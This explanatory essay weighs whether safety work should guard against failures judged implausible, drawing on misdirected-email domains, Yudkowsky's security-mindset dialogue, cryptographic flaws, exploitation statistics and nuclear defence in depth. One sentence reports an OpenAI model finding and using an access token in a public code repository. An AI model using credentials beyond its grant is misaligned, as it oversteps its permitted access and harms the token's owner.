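# Security mindset and defence in depth: should safety work guard against failures judged implausible?

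## What does it mean to guard against an implausible failure?

An implausible failure is one that the people responsible for a system think too unlikely to plan for, such as a reactor accident that no plant has ever had, or an AI system doing something its developers believe it has no way to do. Everyone agrees that engineers who build dangerous or valuable systems should plan for likely failures, but people disagree about implausible ones. In computer security and nuclear power, careful engineers often take precautions against them anyway. Some AI safety researchers want AI developers to do the same, while others think this would waste effort or do harm. The basic ideas on both sides are older than the debate about AI.

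### The donotreply.com case

Companies that send automatic email, such as an airline's notice of a delayed flight, often don't want replies. Many of them used a made-up return address, donotreply@donotreply.com. They did not own donotreply.com, the domain that determines where the mail goes, and they seem to have assumed that anything sent there would vanish. In fact, somebody had registered the domain and was receiving the mail. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the story in 2008 in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the university's CITP Blog.

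The owner of DoNotReply.com, Chet Faliszek, had bought the name in 2000 as a lark. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), which drew on Brian Krebs's reporting for the Washington Post, he received customer service mail meant for Capital One, network diagrams and vulnerability data from a New Jersey bank, and messages from the Department of Homeland Security. Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008) adds that he received reports on supplies and locations for American troops in Iraq, and that companies constantly threatened to sue him for having their documents. He got the mail without breaking into anything. Some came from customers who hit "reply", and some came from mail servers, which commonly send a notice to the return address when a message can't be delivered. Some of those notices contained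 a copy of the original message.

A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, in this case a reply or a returned message reaching a stranger. A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what means, and which of these the design must withstand. The companies probably never wrote one for their return addresses. If they had, it might have listed a customer who ignores the instruction not to reply and, at worst, gets no answer. It would also have needed to include the mail server that answers automatically and the person who owns the domain.

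Bruce Schneier, a security expert, did much to popularise the term security mindset with *The Security Mindset*, a March 2008 post on his blog Schneier on Security. His example is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a stranger wrote on the card. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several engineers fairly objected in the comments that good engineering has always included thinking about failure.

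Felten's addition matters more for implausible failures. Schneier points to no terrible consequence of misdirected ants, yet a security person still feels that somebody should have prevented it. Felten calls such cases "harmless failures" and says that security people try to stamp them out because a clever adversary can often combine several into something serious. A company using donotreply.com could have stayed out of trouble in two ways. It could have worked out what mail might go there and realised that some of it was dangerous, if it was clever enough. Or it could have refused to let mail go to an unknown place, without first working out what harm would follow. Felten says that the second approach always protects you, but it works only for somebody who has noticed the oddity. One of his readers suspected that the companies never had, because it hadn't occurred to them that people might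 reply anyway or that software would use the address regardless of its meaning.

The security mindset consists of two habits, asking how a system can be made to fail and removing assumptions that its safety depends on instead of betting that they hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers the second the deeper skill in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

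Defence in depth is a different idea from the security mindset, and the two combine well. It means arranging several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause disaster on its own. A company could use a return address at its own domain, keep the original text out of bounce notices, and confirm that a customer's address is real before sending anything private to it. Then, if a new employee gets the return address wrong, the stranger who receives the bounced mail sees much less private information. Nuclear engineers, who have taken the idea furthest, distinguish five levels.

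### Three senses of "implausible"

People who call a failure implausible may mean that they estimate a tiny probability for it, that they know of no mechanism that could cause it, or that nobody has ever seen it happen. It is easy to switch between these different claims mid-argument.

One reason to call a failure implausible is that its estimated probability is low. A programmer commenting on Felten's post described file formats that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of characters. If the same string appeared by chance inside the attachment, the program reading the file would cut it in the wrong place. For a 32-byte string he put the odds at 1 in 2^192, a number with 58 digits. He thought some programs probably don't check for this, and at those odds the check is hardly necessary. An estimate can also be used to compare the expected loss from a failure with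 the cost of preventing it. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so removing the risk is worth paying $1,000 a year for, but not $100,000, if money captures all the harm.

A low estimate calls for an inspection of the assumptions behind it. In the programmer's example, the figure of 1 in 2^192 is calculated correctly, but it assumes that the string is properly random. Software might instead build the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter. Somebody who knows those things can predict the string and plant it in a file, which raises the probability to at least 1 in 100.

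When no one knows of a mechanism for a failure, there is no calculation to check. Someone who says "I can't see how that could happen" sometimes has a positive reason, such as that a toy with no battery and no plug will not electrocute a child. Often the speaker has only failed to think of a way. It is useful to find out which is the case by studying the system or paying outsiders to attack it. If doubt remains, the designer can try to make the outcome safe however the failure happens. New ways for a failure to happen do appear. In July 2026 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that attackers had begun to buy web addresses that AI language models invent, and to host phishing pages there for the people the models misdirect. A company listing the ways somebody might profit from a non-existent address in 2008 would have had no reason to include that one.

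A failure may also seem implausible because it has no precedent, even when its mechanism is well understood. One reader of Schneier's essay recalled working for a firm that controlled the heating in public buildings. Anyone could telephone the modem on its mainframe and connect without a password. He repeatedly told his boss that a caller could disable the alarms on a school boiler, shut off its pressure valves and start it up. His boss did nothing until the film *WarGames* came out, in which teenagers dial into a military computer, and then brought in a procedure that kept the modem switched off. The anecdote comes from an internet comment and can't be checked, but many people who have worked in an office will recognise a boss who has a risk explained to him repeatedly and acts only once he has seen an example, even a fictional one.

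A lack of past incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone would have noticed them. A company that used donotreply.com would see nothing unusual when a stranger read its mail. Faliszek had owned the domain for about eight years when newspapers took up the story, so a clean incident log in 2007 was almost no evidence about whether a company was leaking mail.

When judging whether a failure is plausible, it also matters whose history one consults. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) found that the restaurant chain Chipotle was sending job applicants emails that pointed to chipotlehr.com, a domain it had never registered. Anyone could have bought the domain and read mail meant for its HR department. A similar problem with noreply.net came to light in August 2026. *Исследователь купил домен noreply.net и получает сотни тысяч писем* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports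 that the security researcher Cory Solovewicz had received 401,796 messages through the domain since December 2024, 28,365 of them with attachments. Another researcher, Mike Sheward, bought deleteduser.com for about $15 and received mail from three organisations within the hour. Later, the systems of an AI company that monitors safety compliance at industrial sites in the Middle East sent him thousands of surveillance camera images. By then the failure had an 18-year-old precedent, so anyone who thought it had never happened needed to read about other people's accidents.

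### Accidents and attacks

Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against accidents, and security is protection against deliberate attack, though "AI safety" usually covers both. Past frequency is a reasonable guide to the probability of an accident as long as conditions stay the same. But a failure's rarity in ordinary use gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare case.

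Pat Cahalan, another of Schneier's commenters, distinguished unintelligent failures, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, from failures that an intelligent being engineers. But he wrote that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer than to the security person, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malice. A reader of Felten's post doubted that the distinction mattered at all. He argued that in a system that handles billions of events, chance produces more devious failures than any human opponent could. He models breakdowns as attacks simply because he considers it the best way to find them.

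The donotreply.com failure involves both accidents and possible attacks. Faliszek attacked nobody, and most of the mail reached him by accident. But Spam Resource's *no reply not your domain yes problem* (2026), written by an email specialist whose own similar domain gets more than 600 messages a day, points out that a criminal owner could request password resets for accounts opened with a fake address at the domain and take them over. A threat model limited to accidents would include only the leak of personal data, while one that allowed for a hostile person would also include theft. AI systems can be harder still to classify. In *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own* (Kenst, 2026), for example, an OpenAI model found and used an access token in a public code repository.

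### Ignore it, block it, or design it out

Someone faced with a doubtful failure can ignore it, add a barrier against it, or redesign the system so that it cannot matter.

Ignoring an implausible failure is not always negligent. Everyday life is full of weaknesses like the one Schneier noticed in a mail-order ant farm, whose maker would send live ants to any address. One of his readers had considered what a thief would want from his car. He wrote that he doesn't always lock the car, which has no roof or windows in summer, but usually takes off the front of the radio and locks that away.

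A barrier obstructs a failure but leaves it possible. Solovewicz and Sheward have between them bought more than 30 placeholder domains to keep them from criminals. This blocks only those names. Solovewicz checked 7,136 candidates and found 328 with an inbox that would accept mail for any address at the domain. Some barriers are worse than useless. The companies in the 2008 story had confidentiality notices on their email, and people shouted at Faliszek for reading messages marked private. Shostack + Friends Blog described the notices as a greater mistake than the bad address, because they led people without technical knowledge to think they were protected.

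Redesign removes the dependence on the doubtful assumption. A company can write donotreply@ followed by its own domain, so that replies come back to the company. For dummy accounts in a database, it can use a name ending in ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. No one then has to estimate how much mail would go astray or who might read it. But some assumption usually remains. The company now relies on keeping its own domain, and Digital Trends' *This bizarre email flaw is leaking corporate secrets* warns that an organisation can lose control of a domain, allowing an outsider to register it and read mail sent to the supposedly dead addresses.

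The email case is also unusually easy, because changing a return address takes almost no effort. Disagreement starts with cases like a reactor or an AI system, where removing an assumption may take years of work or make the system less useful for its purpose.

### The two positions

Those who favour precautions against implausible failures say that the precautions take little effort compared with the harm they might prevent, and that human judgement about what can't happen is too fallible to rely on. Competent organisations have made this kind of misjudgement with email for two decades. In Xataka's *Parecía la dirección de correo más inútil de Internet*, Solovewicz attributes the problem to people taking "noreply" to mean safe and unused, and to developers' dummy addresses ending up in live systems. The organisations relied on an assumption without examining it or weighing the risk. On this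 view, developers of advanced AI have more reason for care than a company's mail department, since they understand their systems less well and some of the possible failures might be irreversible. If the first such failure is catastrophic, they cannot wait for a precedent. A design that stays safe even if its makers are wrong is therefore worth the effort, even when they feel fairly sure they are right.

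Sceptics say that most imagined failures never happen, while guarding against them always takes money and skilled people away from problems that are already hurting someone. Precautions can also backfire. Word to the Wise, a blog on email practice, makes the familiar complaint that when security gets in the way, sensible and well-meaning people find a way round it, which leaves the system less secure than before. Each added layer is one more thing to maintain and misunderstand, and secrecy can keep knowledge from people who would have used it to fix something. There is also no natural place to stop. The entry on security mindset at LessWrong, a forum where the idea has many admirers, acknowledges that a designer could go on finding and patching flaws forever. An imaginative person can always describe one more disaster, and sceptics ask what would justify ignoring it if "that's very unlikely"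 is no longer a good enough reason.

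## Why do security engineers fix flaws nobody expects to be exploited?

Security engineers fix flaws that seem very unlikely to be exploited because attackers go looking for the rare case. Yudkowsky quantified the difference this makes in his 2017 dialogue for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Its characters are Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional.

### One bad input in 10^2300

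Amber wonders why security needs to be a separate subject when programmers already try to stop their programs misbehaving. Coral asks her to suppose that a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose also that a googol of them (10^100) make the program do something its designer never intended. Then only one input in 10^2300 is bad. A computer trying a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27, and its chance of having hit a bad one would be about 1 in 10^2273.

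An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Say a programmer sets aside room for a 100-character name and forgets to check the length. No customer has a name of 5,000 characters, so the program may run for years without trouble. Then an attacker sends 5,000 characters, written so that the part that spills over makes the computer run his own instructions. Amber finds this far-fetched and suspects that people who choose "password" as their password are the bigger problem. Coral says you have to guard against both.

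Coral attributes the danger more to persistent search than to the attacker's intelligence. Anything that keeps pushing a system towards particular outcomes can take it into states it would never reach by chance. Yudkowsky had AI in mind, but whether the reasoning applies to AI is a separate question.

### Hiding the password file, or not needing to

Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". Her example is a computer's file of user passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the file, so he puts it in a protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Amber thinks this must help, since the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why he doesn't encrypt the key too, and keep going until he has seven keys in seven places. A thief who can read the disk directly, bypassing the software that protects the files,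 can probably read all seven.

The deeper solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and stores only the result. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares it with the stored hash. A thief can't log in by typing the hashes he stole, so the design no longer depends on keeping the disk unreadable. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash has a hidden weakness. She would also add a "salt", a different random string for each password, before hashing, so that a thief can't test one guess against every user at once.

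Removing one assumption usually leaves others. A site that hashes its passwords no longer assumes that its database will stay secret, but it still assumes that the hashed passwords will be hard to guess. In 2012 about 6.5 million hashed passwords from LinkedIn appeared online. The company had used a fast hash without salt, so people soon recovered many of the passwords by hashing guesses and looking for matches.

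To find such assumptions, Coral advises writing down the facts that a system's safety depends on and asking whether you believe them. She rejects "Nobody can guess the password" because it only restates the hope. She would instead state that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^50 possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, an attacker's chance of guessing a given password is at most about 1 in 1,100. The limit of a trillion depends in turn on the login system refusing attempts less than a second apart, and on the attacker having under a month and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections.

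An attacker who has stolen the hashes can ignore all that and guess on his own machine. A single graphics card can make ten billion guesses a second against a fast hash, so he would get through all 2^50 possibilities in about 31 hours. This is why designers now choose deliberately slow hashes for passwords.

The same habit explains why some engineers treat a harmless-looking crash as an emergency. OpenBSD, the secure operating system project, counts any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid would first want evidence that someone could use the crash to steal data. Coral thinks the crash already shows that the designers were wrong about how their code behaves, so they can't know what else it might do.

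In *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from more than 20 years of software security failures, a professional tester describes a client who blocked attacks one at a time. Every year the tester broke into the same form on the client's website by getting the page to display text that visitors' browsers would run as a program. Every year the client added a filter for the latest version of the attack, and the tester came back with a new one. The proper fix was to encode whatever the page displayed, so that browsers would treat it as plain text. The tester estimates that similar fixes, which make it impossible for a developer to introduce the flaw, exist for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities.

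Coral wants one main defence that should hold by itself, and she warns against relying on several weaker ones that might each work. In her story, an amateur invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, assuming they can't all be breakable. The US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who cracks it in an afternoon. Coral welcomes extra layers only if they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to work on.

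Some of Coral's claims go well beyond her arguments. She says that people without the security mindset always fail to secure a complex system, and suspects that many can never learn it. Yudkowsky offers no data for either claim, and Coral wins arguments easily because she is fictional. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she insists that everything an attacker can reach, and everything connected to it, must be robust. Qubes OS, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, is a partial counterexample. Its designers expect programs to have security flaws and concentrate on securing the much smaller piece of software that keeps the compartments apart.

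### Theoretical flaws that became practical

Confidence in hash functions has also proved misplaced. Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991, and software makers used it to produce short fingerprints of files, assuming that nobody could make two files with the same fingerprint. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin, a German cryptographer, found a weakness in its internals, and specialists began advising people to switch to other hash functions. In 2004 Wang Xiaoyun and colleagues produced two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The result was easy to regard as a curiosity because the inputs were short strings of gibberish.

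In December 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a credential that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. The companies that issue such credentials then moved away from MD5, but a Microsoft licensing service kept using it. In 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's warning, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had exploited the MD5 weakness to forge a Microsoft signature, so Windows machines accepted the program as an official update.

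Memory chips hold bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading one row repeatedly can disturb its neighbours and flip bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer. In March 2015 Google's Project Zero team used such flips to take full control of a Linux computer, although Rowhammer had at first looked like a reliability problem that might cause a crash at worst.

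Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in January 2018, exploits a way that processors save time. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work has already changed how quickly it can fetch certain data. Another program can work out secrets by measuring how long those fetches take. Processors had worked this way since the 1990s.

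These cases only partly support Coral. Spies used the MD5 flaw against real targets. Rowhammer and Spectre worked in laboratories, but publicly known criminal attacks that used them are hard to find. The fixes may have kept attackers away, or attackers may always have had something easier to try. Some of the Spectre fixes also slowed computers down.

Theoretical flaws that became practical are also easier to remember than those that didn't. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues found a way to break AES-128, a standard cipher, about four times faster than trying every key. Trying every key takes up to 2^128 attempts, so the faster attack was still impractical, and AES remained the standard.

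### Preparing for a computer that nobody has built

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the problems that cryptography relies on to protect web traffic, software updates and bank transfers. Nobody has built one large enough, yet governments and companies are replacing that cryptography. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a common kind of key would take under a million qubits, the basic units of such a machine, running for less than a week, down from the 20 million qubits he and a colleague estimated in 2019. The general-purpose quantum computers of 2025 had around a thousand at most.

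Waiting until a quantum computer can break today's encryption would be too late for some secrets, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it then. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the systems, and z the years until such a computer exists. Data is at risk if x + y > z. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs ten years to replace its systems should start now unless it is confident that no such computer will exist for 35 years. It can have good reason to start even if it thinks the computer is unlikely to arrive in any given year.

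By 2026 the move to post-quantum cryptography was well under way but far from complete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and its draft plan would forbid the vulnerable methods after 2035. The European Union had asked member states to begin by the end of 2026 and to finish moving critical systems by 2030. At Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, more than half of the traffic from human visitors used post-quantum key exchange by late 2025, which protects against eavesdroppers who record traffic now to decrypt it later. Digital signatures were further behind, partly because the new ones are large and partly because nobody can use a quantum computer to forge the old ones until a capable machine exists.

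Engineers also allow for mistakes in the new methods. Browsers usually combine a post-quantum key exchange with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed why this was wise by breaking SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection, in about an hour on one processor core. This combination is sounder than Coral's twenty amateur codes because specialists have studied each part and the parts depend on different mathematics.

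### How many flaws do attackers use?

As far as anyone can tell, most flaws listed in the public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), never hurt anybody. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, about one in 431.

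Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports a higher figure from the security firm VulnCheck. He takes the number of flaws first seen in attacks during a period, whatever their age, and divides it by the number published in that period. The ratio was 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck and Google evidently count different things, since VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months and Google recorded 141 in eight. On either count, attackers were seen using fewer than two flaws for every hundred published.

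AI has changed the number of flaws found much more than the number exploited. New CVEs per month rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,004 in October, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The total jumped sharply around April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners to find bugs.

Attacks grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws had risen 105% in a year by October, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited had risen 37%. Microsoft's September release covered 975 flaws, three of which attackers had used. Google's count of exploited flaws rose faster than additions to the government's list, from between 10 and 11 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026.

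It is less clear whether the flaws AI finds are more dangerous. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they attributed to AI would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. They said this was largely because researchers had used AI to search sensitive software. Attackers targeted one AI-found flaw, in a remote-access product from BeyondTrust, within four days of its disclosure.

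The share of known flaws that attackers use has fallen, mainly because the number of known flaws has grown. It may rise again, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published. The measured share also leaves out attacks that nobody notices. And because software makers fix most flaws they learn about, the low share doesn't show how many flaws attackers would use without those fixes.

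Estimating how likely a flaw is to be exploited still helps engineers decide what to fix first, because no company can treat 17,000 flaws a month as emergencies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advises fixing a flaw in as little as three days if, for example, attackers are already using it or could automate an attack. Coral's advice applies earlier, while engineers are still designing the system and one decision can remove a whole class of flaws.

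### Can anything argue a precaution out?

Some critics find fault with the logic of security advice. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an attack can show that a system is insecure, but nothing can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. This makes it impossible to refute an expert's claim that some measure is necessary for security, since that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a big online shop for 15 years without incident, but even that doesn't refute the advice to use a stronger one. People can therefore argue for a countermeasure by pointing to a new or merely imagined attack, but no observation can show that the countermeasure is unnecessary.

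The list of precautions therefore keeps growing, and can become impossible to follow. Experts tell people to use a different password for every account. Herley reports that someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

He accepts that a good precaution may show no effect for a long time. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than those on a ship without them until a ship sinks. His partial remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Ships do sink, so people can check the claim about lifeboats. But if the condition is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", people can always disagree about whether it was met.

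Organisations do sometimes drop a precaution. In 2017 NIST advised against making people change their passwords at regular intervals, which had been a standard rule for years. Researchers at the University of North Carolina had shown in 2010 that someone who knows an old password can often guess its replacement, because people alter passwords in predictable ways. Herley could reply that this finding doesn't prove the rule useless. But the finding did show that the benefit was smaller than people had believed, and everyone could see the nuisance.

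Herley's argument hardly weakens the case for the kind of fix that Coral prefers. He points out that an unnecessary measure wastes effort only once if the work is one-off, but keeps wasting it if people have to keep doing the work. Hashing a password file is mostly a one-off job for programmers, while regular password changes take effort from every user indefinitely. The claim that a design is sufficient can also be corrected, because one successful attack refutes it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends using each counterexample to improve the security claim.

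### Mossad or not-Mossad

James Mickens, who also worked at Microsoft, made a related complaint humorously in *This World of Ours* (2014). He divides all adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everybody else. He says a good password and some care with suspicious email will probably be enough against everybody else, but nothing will help against the Mossad, because if you encrypt your web traffic they will replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. His serious complaint was about priorities. He thought researchers were spending their time on exotic attacks, such as controlling a pacemaker by radio, when he wanted an easy way to make strong passwords he could remember.

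Commenters on *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) replied that a defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop an intelligence agency. Encryption makes spying on everybody expensive, so the agency has to pick its targets. One commenter predicted that former intelligence staff would sell their methods, narrowing the gap between the Mossad and other attackers. The gap did narrow two years later, but through a leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to spread through British hospitals.

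### Proof of concept or get out

To discourage far-fetched warnings, many security people expect anyone who reports a flaw to show a working attack. The norm, put politely, is "proof of concept or get out". It counters an incentive to warn about everything, since an expert who dismisses a threat that later turns out to be real looks foolish for years, while people soon forget a warning about something that never happened. A demonstration takes effort and is hard to argue with. In the case of MD5, the forged credential of 2008 persuaded issuers to act after 12 years of warnings had failed to.

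AI has made the norm harder to apply because it can write convincing demonstrations that don't work. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, up 16.5% on the year before. AI-generated code accounted for much of the increase, and much of that code did nothing. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky finds that such fakes are hard to tell from working exploits and that checking them delays real fixes.

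Proving that a flaw can be exploited can take more work than fixing it. OpenBSD's developers, for example, fix a crash without asking anyone to build an attack on it. Proof can also come too late. A full demonstration of a quantum attack would require a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and whoever had one could already read years of recorded messages.

### Losses a business can live with

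Companies that handle money often tolerate some crime. Suppose an online shop has sales of $10 million a year and loses $50,000 to fraud. A stricter check would halve the loss, saving $25,000, but would turn away 1% of honest sales. At a profit margin of 30%, the shop would lose $30,000 in profit on those sales, so it is better off without the stricter check. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments, made the general case for tolerating some fraud in a 2022 essay called *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*.

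The calculation works when losses are frequent enough to measure, small enough to survive and possible to repay. Yudkowsky accepts something similar in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where his character Coral says that if software can't destroy anything important, it is probably better to fix bugs as they turn up. She admits that robustness adds a lot of development time. Her very optimistic minimum for a novel system is an extra two years or 50%, whichever is less. She is discussing a company that plans to use a fleet of drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She asks whether the company could repay every customer if it lost a whole day's goods, and whether it would notice a problem in time. The answer is no, so she thinks the world would be better off if the company didn't exist.

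Tolerating the risk sometimes makes sense for a company only because other people bear much of the loss. *Security Mindset* gives the example of TJX, an American retailer that disclosed in 2007 that thieves had taken the details of tens of millions of payment cards. TJX paid millions of dollars in fines, and its share price soon recovered. Its customers and their banks had to deal with the stolen card details but had no say in how well TJX protected them.

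## How do nuclear engineers decide which accidents to guard against?

Regulators cannot wait for meltdowns to learn how often they happen, so they decide in advance which accidents a nuclear plant must survive. At first they relied on engineers' judgement of which accidents were credible. Since the 1970s they have also used calculated probabilities, but engineers disagree about whether a low enough probability can justify leaving out a precaution.

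### Design-basis accidents

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. If the cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts. The possibility of a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water shaped early designs more than any other accident. Under American rules from 1974, the designer must assume that this pipe snaps in two, that the plant loses its outside power supply, and that one important piece of emergency equipment fails, however unlikely that combination is. The designer must then show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

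A design-basis accident is one that the rules require a plant to withstand. Engineers can't analyse every possible accident, so each design-basis accident represents a group that would affect the plant in similar ways. The standard account of the method is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1996. It explains that engineers originally chose the accidents by estimating roughly how often the starting event, such as a broken pipe, happens in industry generally. The choice of accidents therefore depends on a judgement of probability, even though the designer then has to ignore it.

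Accidents worse than those a plant is designed to withstand are called "beyond design basis". One example is a sudden burst of the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel. INSAG-10 accepts that several independent defences against this may not be feasible. Engineers instead choose the steel carefully, make the vessel stronger than it needs to be and keep inspecting it. They then assume that it won't burst. Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue, would want to remove that assumption, but in most reactors nobody has a practical way to do so.

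### Five levels of defence

Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces the term "defence in depth" to the trench warfare of the First World War. Nuclear engineers took it up in the 1950s. INSAG-10 describes five levels, each meant to work if the one before it fails:

1. Prevent faults, for example by making pipes from proven materials with strength to spare.
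2. Catch faults early, for example with a system that automatically limits the reactor's power.
3. Control design-basis accidents, for example with emergency pumps that replace the water lost through a broken pipe.
4. Limit accidents beyond the design basis, for example by filling the containment (the strong, sealed structure around the reactor) with nitrogen so that hydrogen can't burn there.
5. Protect people if radioactive material escapes, for example by evacuating them.

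The fourth and fifth levels are precautions against accidents that the first three should have made very unlikely. INSAG-10 says that dropping evacuation plans because the earlier levels look good would be inconsistent with defence in depth. But it allows looser rules for the fourth level, where engineers may use their best estimate of how the plant will behave instead of the pessimistic assumptions required for the first three. INSAG-10 mentions a severe flood as one of the conditions that original designs left out because of their very low probability.

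Some fourth-level measures work even if no one predicted the accident. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms. Operators who see the water level falling can follow the steps for restoring it before they know the cause.

All five levels depend on people doing their jobs properly. The IAEA's experts began to use the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and defined it in *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991). An organisation has a safety culture if its habits and priorities give safety problems the attention they deserve, ahead of production and deadlines when necessary. Its staff question what they are doing and don't follow procedures mechanically. The experts predicted that everyone in the industry would respond, "But this is what we do already", so they listed things an outsider could check, such as whether a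 plant has an independent safety unit that reports to senior managers.

### Calculating how often a core will melt

A designer who follows the list of design-basis accidents can't tell which of the remaining dangers is largest. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to identify it. Engineers start with an event that could start an accident and draw an event tree, a diagram of what happens if each safety system works or fails. They estimate the chance of each failure, often from the records of individual pumps and valves, and multiply the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely that path is.

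Here is one path through a simple tree, with invented numbers:

| What goes wrong | Chance | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | once in 20 years | once in 20 years |
| Both emergency generators fail | 1/50 × 1/50 | once in 50,000 years |
| Nobody restores power in time, and the core melts | 3/10 | once in about 170,000 years |
| The containment also fails | 1/2 | once in about 330,000 years |

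The estimate leaves out any starting event that analysts fail to list. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off outside power and drowns both generators. With the same 3 in 10 chance that nobody restores power in time, floods would melt the core about once in 3,300 years, 50 times as often as the path in the table. An analyst who forgot about floods would miss 98% of the combined risk from the two paths, even if every number in the table were right.

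The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the US government. His team studied two American plants and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated design. They also identified an accident the rules did not cover, in which valves fail and water at reactor pressure bursts a weaker pipe outside the containment.

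Critics objected most to the report's summary, which made the risk from 100 reactors look about as small as the risk from meteorites. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated how uncertain its estimates were. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment kept almost all the radioactive material inside. A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had thought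 important. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but had time to correct it because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging clearer instructions, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

The accident made regulators take risk assessment more seriously. INSAG-10 recommends using it to find weaknesses, but warns that it deals poorly with floods and earthquakes, software, some human errors, and a single cause that disables several systems. Risk assessment also can't easily measure the effect of a bad safety culture.

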